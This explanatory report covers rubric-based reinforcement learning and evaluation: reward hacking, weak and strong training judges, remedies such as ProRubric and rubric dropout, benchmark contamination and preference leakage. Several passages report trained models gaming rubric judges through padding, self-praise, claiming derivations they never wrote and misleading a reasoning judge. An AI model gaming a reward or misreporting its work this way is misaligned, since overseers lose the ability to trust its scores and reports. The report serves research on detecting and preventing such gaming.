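Of the 50 outputs from teammates who could see the booking agent's messages, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another source. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the error had spread. The three new judges found nearly the same effect when they counted mentions, so a better judge wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

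It is less certain whether sharing messages spreads errors at all. The result rests on ten trials with shared messages, and no human has yet checked the labels. In later trials with two Claude judges, the effect was −0.051 when both judges had to agree that an agent asserted a wrong value, and +0.016 when one judge was enough.

The miscounting biased the comparison, because sharing messages gave the agents more errors to report. Fine-tuning could cause the same problem in a rubric score. The tenancy rubric deducts 8 points if the answer tells the tenant to set the deposit against the rent. If a fine-tuned model learned to warn tenants against this, and the judge counted any mention of the idea as meeting the criterion, adding this good advice would lower an otherwise perfect answer's score from 1.00 to 13/21 = 0.62.

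## What happens to the score when a model is trained on rubrics

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's answers, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge gives credit for something that doesn't deserve it, the model can learn to produce it.

### How a score becomes a reward

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

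1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically 8 or 16.
2. The training judge, whose scores serve as the reward, checks each answer against the rubric.
3. A program compares each answer's rubric score $R_i$ with the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

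Suppose a model wrote the three original answers to the tenancy question, which score 0.71, 0.33 and 0.52. The average is 0.52, so $A_i$ is +1.22 for answer A, −1.22 for answer B and 0 for answer C. Training then favours answers like A over answers like B, but it does not discourage answer C, which fails to tell the tenant that she owes the rent.

As in a before-and-after comparison, a bonus that the judge gives to every answer cancels out, but errors that depend on the answer don't. Suppose the judge passes an answer on the date criterion whenever it mentions any date, even one that doesn't meet the criterion. If few answers do this before training, the error barely affects the model's average score. But each answer that does it gains 6 points on the others in its group, so the model learns to mention dates. By the end of training, nearly every answer may benefit from the error. The judge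 hasn't changed, but its false-accept rate on this model's answers has risen, so a comparison with experts made before training no longer describes how accurately it scores them.

Researchers call this reward hacking: the model raises its reward without getting better at the task.

### Weak and strong training judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical questions and, in separate runs, on science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, the researchers had three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

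The researchers compared the model's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_i$ be 1 if the training judge marks criterion $i$ as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_i$ be 1 if all three reference judges mark it as unmet. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that the reference judges unanimously reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

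| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate leaves out criteria that the training judge had already credited, so it isn't the share of the trained model's score that was false. According to the reference judges, the medical score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36, so the model did improve on the rubric at first. The exploitation rate may have risen partly because real improvements ran out while false credit continued at the same pace.

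HealthBench gives clearer evidence that the later training made the model worse. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, graded 1,000 conversations. The untrained model scored 0.214. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score was 0.316 at step 450.

The two training judges look much more alike in an ordinary validation study. On medical answers by older GPT-4 models, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 against experts. GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2, about the same as the reference judges, which had 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the reference judges' own mistakes, although all three would have had to make the same mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but found a similar rise in the exploitation rate when they trained models with 14 and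 32 billion parameters.

GPT-5.4 and a smaller model were also used to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples below illustrate these errors using the criterion "Works out that 60 days from 1 March end on 30 April".

| Judge's error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The answer mentions 60 days but gives no end date |
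| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The answer says April's rent is due, and the judge infers the end date |
| Matches the topic or a related idea, not the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses notice periods in general |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but the kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

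### Better with the rubric, worse without it

A model can also exploit the rubric when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't have it.

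The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed after training.

| Quality | Questions like those in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the training rubrics was for content that an answer should include, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every way it might be wrong or padded. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of safety disclaimers that answers included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any type of criterion.

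The prompt for the judges without a rubric still listed conciseness as one of five qualities and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. With a different prompt, they might have penalized the longer answers less. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by the prompt. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the original in about 57% of the conversations that had a clear winner both with and without the rubric.

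### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the same reversal to how the reward adds up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training didn't use. These include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

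Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Separate runs that tracked the decline showed most of it in the first 50 steps. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The study attributes this to compensation, the same property that lets answer C score 0.52 without the right conclusion. In a weighted sum, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water may add as much to the score as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance. Any model can add the reminder, so training produces reminders sooner than better decisions.

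The researchers tested this before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the change in reward, on a 100-point scale, under the weighted sum and under their alternative, ProRubric.

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
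| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, so smaller changes may be noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice barely lowers the reward. If the effects add up, an answer that drops the advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. A developer can run this test on a reward before training begins.

### All-or-nothing groups

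ProRubric divides a rubric into two to five groups, and the answer earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$, by meeting a desirable criterion or avoiding a fault. The reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the sum of their weights, ignoring minus signs. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group.

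In the tenancy rubric, one group could contain the conclusion, the date calculation and the deposit fault, with a weight of 24, and the other the two criteria about the email, with a weight of 5. Answer C then scores 5/29 = 0.17, because the date calculation no longer makes up for the missing conclusion. But answers A and B also score 0.17, each for a different failure, and three identical scores give GRPO no training signal. In the study, putting all the criteria in one group produced identical rewards for about two thirds of the sets of answers.

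The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward. Apart from the original model's, all scores are averages of three training runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
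| Weighted sum plus a criterion on answering the question and staying in scope | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost. Its all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because a version that gave partial credit for each group worked just as well, as did a single overall score from a judge that read the whole rubric. None of these three rewards had the judge score each criterion alone and add up the results.

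The study argues that length is not the cause, since the tighter limit barely helped. This is only partly convincing, because answers written under that limit were still more than twice as long as the original model's. But ProRubric's answers were even longer and scored almost 10 points higher on appropriateness, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The extra criterion on staying in scope recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria, which recovered 8.9. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that important criteria were missing. However, the extra criterion covers almost the same thing as the appropriateness measure, so an improvement was to be expected. Combining the criterion with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the original model.

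### How much depends on the judge

A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both coverage and appropriateness, and no clinicians read the answers. On answers that physicians had graded for HealthBench, the judge's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a measure like macro-F1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

When scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose by 17.7 points, compared with 5.5 under the other judge, and appropriateness fell by 8.2 points, compared with 28.1. Coverage rose and appropriateness fell under both judges, but the size of each change is uncertain.

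Without a rubric, the two judges agreed on which model was better in medicine but not in science. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model to the trained one in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original in only 1.2% of such pairs, while Luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the extra content as worth the length, and Luna didn't. A developer who used only one of these judges could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the science answers, and we can't tell which judge is right without experts.

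### Imitating good answers instead

Models can also be trained on rubrics through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate a fixed set of answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a published set of answers, each the highest-scoring of six on a rubric. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, including on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. The original model's HealthBench score is slightly lower than in the previous table because the set of questions differs.

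| Training | HealthBench | Appropriateness | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.1 | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 31.9 | 26.0 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, ProRubric | 34.7 | 36.8 | 65.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's advice to patients but apparently made it worse at exam questions. Its HealthBench score rose by 9 points and its appropriateness score by 12, but it answered about 73 fewer of MedQA's 1,273 questions correctly.

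The three tests measure different things. HealthBench mostly measures coverage, and the fine-tuning data consisted of answers chosen for coverage. The appropriateness criteria check whether the main advice is clear and suits the user. MedQA requires the model to pick one option, which takes medical knowledge and some reasoning but no skill in explaining. The fine-tuned model may have lost knowledge, or practice at writing open-ended answers may have made it worse at choosing between options, and the results don't show which. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the MedQA score fell by only 1.2 points, from 69.0 to 67.8, while the HealthBench score rose by 9.0.

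### Claims in place of content

Some trained models write answers that convince the judge they are good without supplying the content. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning on science questions. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers by a larger model that could see the rubric, and the other was distillation, in which the larger model guides the smaller model word by word while the smaller model writes its own answers.

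After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of the answers from the model prepared by fine-tuning contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer, compared with 1.7% for the distilled model. One answer received full marks for stating that it had derived a formula, although it contained no derivation. The distilled model wrote out formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

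The researchers then had the same judge, Qwen3-32B, regrade the answers that contained these phrases, and told it not to give credit for such claims. The average score fell by more than half, from 0.830 to 0.404, for the model prepared by fine-tuning, but only from 0.894 to 0.889 for the distilled model.

In these runs, it is hard to say what started the behaviour. The larger model's instructions were to maximise the rubric score, so its answers may already have contained such claims. To test cause and effect directly, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to the reward:

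$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature and 0 if not. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training with the clean judge raised this to 47.4. Adding a bonus for certain words gave 44.4, one for phrases that bless the reader gave 43.2, and one for self-praise gave 36.1, well below the untrained model. The trained runs differed only in the bonus, so apart from chance variation, it must account for most of the gaps between their scores.

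The model exploited the added bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the irrelevant feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training for quality then made the feature more common too. This suggests that a developer who sees no hacking after 100 steps may still see it later.

### Comparing the remedies

Rubric dropout makes a rubric harder to exploit by scoring answers on a random subset of its criteria at each training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out 30% or 50% of the criteria each time, using the same selection for every answer in a group so that the scores stayed comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is included. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

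When Qwen3-8B was trained on all the rubric criteria (no dropout), its reference score on HealthBench Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain scores that move in opposite directions. Dropping half the criteria during training raised the reference score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, by about 2 points on HealthBench Hard, to 30.1%, and by 7 points on ResearchQA, a set of science questions, to 57.4%.

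Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On HealthBench Hard, the best scores during training were nearly the same with and without dropout. On ResearchQA, the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%. Stopping there would have worked much better than continuing with dropout, which gave an average of 57.4%. A developer needs a reference judge to find the peak. The researchers' reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, but they ran it only every 20 steps.

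Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together gave better results at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the HealthBench Hard average from 28.2% to 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

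Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no reference judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. As training teaches the model what rubrics usually ask for, this gap shrinks. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the reference judges' score peaked.

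In the same work, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when given them and 0.25 when not. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of the shortfall in a low score may therefore come from the model not being told what the rubric's author wanted, although the rubric also supplies facts the model may have lacked.

Stronger training judges help more than dropout does, but they have limits too. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge cut the loss in overall quality, as rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied general tasks and found that when judges scored answers without reasoning first, larger ones delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.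 Giving such a judge a rubric improved its agreement with a stronger reference judge but didn't prevent the hacking either.

One model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring learned to mislead both that judge and the reference judge. The reference judge's scores rose throughout training, so the problem seemed solved until the researchers read the answers. The model also did well on a public benchmark with a different judge. A high score from a strong, separate judge can thus come from hacking, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

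Regrading with a warning, as in the science study, takes little effort but can expose only tricks that someone has already noticed. When Wang, Shi and colleagues stopped telling the larger model to maximise the score, the smaller model learned a new trick, writing outlines of answers, and the judge gave those credit too.

Other methods try to close the gaps in advance. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) adds explicit checks that an answer contains the required information or action, and across its medical tasks it does better than training on a fixed rubric. These checks address two of the errors Mahmoud and colleagues list, partial and implied content.

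### Gains that other tests confirmed

Training on rubrics can produce real improvements. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, a model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, measured on new questions with physician-written rubrics and a judge not used in training. This is good evidence of better coverage but weaker evidence of better medical answers overall, because judges working without a rubric rated the model's HealthBench answers lower on factual correctness after the training.

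*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used a stricter check on a system that writes answers from documents it retrieves. Two judges from different model families, neither of which was the training judge, compared each answer with a reference answer without seeing the training rubric. The trained system improved on all three independent measures. Padding an answer to satisfy the rubric would be less likely to work here, because the judges had a correct answer to compare it with.

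*ClinAlign* (2026) found that rubrics edited by physicians gave larger gains on HealthBench than the unedited drafts, and that the gains carried over to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests. The comparison between rubrics is useful to anyone deciding whether to pay for expert editing. The Arena-Hard result is less reassuring, because Liu and colleagues' model did well on that benchmark by misleading the judge.

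Tests that a program can grade avoid this problem. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B on expert criteria for following complex instructions, then tested it on IFEval, which uses instructions a program can check, such as rules about punctuation. Scores didn't fall on eight of the nine types of instruction, and the largest gain was 4.5 percentage points. The results confirm that the model follows instructions better, but IFEval doesn't test knowledge of any specialised field.

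The science runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* come closest to confirming a gain in domain reasoning. After training with the ordinary weighted sum as the reward, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with fixed answers, rose from 42.9 to 49.8, or about 14 more correct answers. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 41.1 to 44.7, but its three training runs ranged from 39.4 to 48.0, so that gain could be chance. The medical runs showed no similar gain. With the same kind of reward, Qwen3-8B's HealthBench score rose by 5 points, but its MedQA score stayed at about 69.

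## How test material leaks into fine-tuning and scoring

Qwen3-8B's higher score on GPQA-Diamond is good evidence of better reasoning only if its training data contained no copies of the questions. Contamination is any route by which test questions, answers, rubrics or a judge's preferences reach the model being tested. When a developer measures the gain from fine-tuning, a question that leaked into the base model's training data can raise the score both before and after fine-tuning, so much of its effect cancels out. A question that leaks during fine-tuning raises only the later score, so its effect is mistaken for a gain.

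### Six routes to an inflated gain

| Route | Example with the tenancy question | What it adds to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The fine-tuning data contain the question and a good answer | Recall of that answer |
| Paraphrase or translation | The tenant becomes a lodger, or the question is in Spanish | Recall of the conclusion and the steps |
| Synthetic data | A model writes practice questions from the same lease or legal guide | Familiarity with the few facts the test uses |
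| Published rubric | The data contain the five criteria and their weights | Points for expected content, such as keeping a copy of the email |
| Repeated selection | The developer tests 20 versions of the model and keeps the best | Luck |
| Format practice | The data contain hundreds of other lease problems with similar rubrics | Skill that may not carry over to other legal work |

Exact copies of test questions can remain in training data even when developers try to remove them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

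In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how training on test questions affects a model's score. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a stronger model's worked answers, with or without half the questions from six mathematics and science tests in the training data. Including the test questions raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%. Brief reinforcement learning on the test questions, in which the model wrote its own answers, made no clear difference.

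*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models got some leaked questions wrong, and that removing the questions flagged as leaked raised some models' accuracy. Removing flagged questions is therefore not a reliable way to correct a score.

In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues found that training on rephrased test questions raised models' scores and that the usual filters missed these questions. Translated questions can also evade detection, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference Leakage*. Fragments of solutions, online discussions and answers distilled from other models can also remain after a developer deletes exact copies, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). A developer may train on such material by accident, because a model asked for practice questions can produce near-copies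 of a public test.

Training on the test's source documents is harder to classify. A model that learns a clinical guideline gains real knowledge, but if a test draws on 20 guidelines and the developer trained on just those 20, the score overstates how much the model knows about the rest of medicine.

Training on published rubrics could raise a model's score a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues found that an untrained model's medical score tripled when it was given the rubrics. That increase is a rough upper limit on the gain from training on rubrics, since a trained model would have to recall them from memory.

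Choosing the version of a model with the highest test score tends to inflate the reported score, even if no test text has leaked. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score 2.8 points above its true level. Real versions answer the same questions and share some of their errors, so the effect is usually smaller. The peak scores in the rubric-dropout experiments are probably somewhat inflated for this reason. A developer can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

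### Practice at one kind of question

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on copies of some benchmark questions improves a model's score on the rest. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or rewritten copies of half a benchmark, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests reasoning about short stories, and MBPP consists of simple programming tasks. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

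| Training material | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, rewritten copies | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, rewritten copies | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved as much on questions it had never seen as on those it had, but it did not improve on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. The evidence that the skill didn't transfer is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark, where an improvement may not have been able to show. Training on rewritten MBPP questions did improve scores on the related programming test, so that training taught more than the format.

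The effect also appeared with fewer copies. The researchers mixed 500 rewritten MuSR questions into 10,000 training examples, which gave each copied question about as many duplicates as they estimated for a typical MBPP question in Olmo's data. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the uncopied half than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo, part of that gap was due to the model without duplicates getting worse during training.

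Practice with a test's format doesn't always help. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models on paraphrases of half of a mathematics benchmark and half of a mixed set covering physics, chemistry, business and finance. Scores on the other halves stayed about the same.

A developer who trains on half of HealthBench and tests on the other half may be measuring the effect of practice on HealthBench questions. This matters a great deal if the claim is about medical reasoning in general, but less if users will ask the same kinds of question, since practice at those is useful.

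### Preference leakage

A score can also rise because the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. Developers often fine-tune a student model on answers written by a larger model. If the judge is that larger model or a related one, it may score the student higher for a style the student learned from those answers. This can happen even if the judge never scores the student during training, unlike when a model learns a training judge's weaknesses.

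Li and colleagues distinguish three relations between the data generator and the judge. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through training, or both can belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

For the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one copy of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions without instruction tuning because the instruction-tuning data could have contained other models' answers. The three large models then judged pairs of the trained copies on two sets of general questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

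Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to the student of model $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60% of the comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. Gemini's student wins the remaining comparisons, 60% with Gemini as judge and 40% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average. The preference leakage score is therefore 20%.

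With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same pairs. The next table covers the relations between generator and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT–Gemini pair.

| Relation | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
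| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and most of the bias remained. The judges in the last row were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They were also weaker models, and a judge that chooses more randomly would have a lower score regardless of its relation to the generator.

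The bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no safe threshold. It fell to 5.2% when the large models chose between pairs of answers for training instead of writing them. Bias was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. Judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for much of the preference.

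The preference leakage score measures how far two judges disagree in favour of their own student models. It can't show which judge is right, because no humans graded the answers in the main experiment. All the large scores involve Gemini, and GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that cancel out.

A separate test did use human labels, on comparisons between GPT-4's students and other models. GPT-4's errors favoured its students by 17.8 percentage points, and adjusting its verdicts using a held-out set reduced this to 7.3. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce the bias here, which was 18.7 points afterwards.

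### Evidence from newer judges

These models date from 2024, and the main experiment used pairwise choices on general questions, not medical or legal rubrics. Newer studies mostly test whether judges favour answers from models in their own family, which is related but doesn't involve trained student models.

In Ansari and colleagues' medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. That average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show whether judges also favor other models in their family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* excludes the judge's own answers. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B's false-accept rate was 1.22 times as high for other models in its family as for unrelated models. The ratio was about 1.0 for two Qwen judges and 0.72 to 0.78 for two Llama judges.

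*LeMat-Synth* (2025) compared four newer judges on data extracted from materials-science papers, using human scores to control for real differences in quality. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly favoured its own output, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored its own somewhat too low.

Preference leakage probably varies a lot between judges, and specific rubric criteria may reduce it. But it arises during fine-tuning, so comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning doesn't remove it. A developer who trains on GPT-written answers should also score both versions of the model with a judge from another model family.

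### How detection works, and how paraphrases get past it

The simplest detectors look for text that appears in both the test and the training data. They need access to the training data, which developers have for their own fine-tuning set but usually not for the base model. Spiesberger and colleagues tested several published filters on rewritten copies of test problems in Olmo's training data. A filter from GPT-3's developers, which looks for shared runs of 13 words, removed 6.1% of the copies of problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and 0.1% of the MBPP copies. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP copies.

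The same search found at least one rewritten copy for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. These figures depend on a broad definition of a copy, which includes any training task whose solution would be enough to solve the test problem. Many MBPP problems are standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list, so any large collection of code would contain them.

Likelihood tests don't need the training data. They check whether a question or its answer is unusually predictable to a model, which would suggest that the model has read it before. Rewording the question removes much of this signal. *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on variants of test questions with different names, settings, numbers or sentence order, which it calls variant contamination. It measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a leaked question as more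 suspicious than a clean one (guessing gives 0.5). For fully fine-tuned models, perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is, had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.56. The best older method reached 0.69 on mathematics but fell below 0.5 on general questions.

Liang and colleagues' own detector has the model answer each question 50 times. For answer $k$, which has $T_k$ tokens, it adds up the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens:

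$$D_k = \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P(t_j)$$

The detector then calculates the variance of $D_k$ across the 50 answers. This variance should be higher for leaked questions, because the model sometimes follows a remembered solution and sometimes works out a new one. The AUC was 0.67 to 0.77 in the same tests, which is better than the older methods in nearly every case but too low to show that a particular question leaked. Answers to open-ended questions vary for many other reasons, so the detector would need recalibrating before use on a rubric benchmark.

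Lan and colleagues compare a model's performance on original and rewritten questions. One original question asks for the average number of pages in six books that make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages per inch. The answer is 160. The rewritten version uses five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages per inch, which changes the answer to 270. The researchers make the model answer without reasoning first, because a model that could work out both answers might do equally well on both questions even if it had memorized the original.

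| Model and test | Original | Paraphrased, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Both models had trained on the MATH questions, and both did much worse when the numbers in those questions were changed. The models showed no such drop on GSM1K, which came out after their training data ended.

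Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the drop into a "contamination confidence":

$$C = \frac{B}{B+1}, \qquad B = \frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p} \quad \text{for } p < 1/e$$

A p-value of 0.01 gives $B$ = 8.0 and $C$ = 0.89. $B$ is the strongest support for contamination that this p-value could give, so the value of $C$ is an upper limit, assuming even prior odds. $C$ doesn't measure how many points the leak added. When the models could reason as usual, they did about equally well on the original and rewritten questions, so remembering the answers had apparently not raised their normal scores much.

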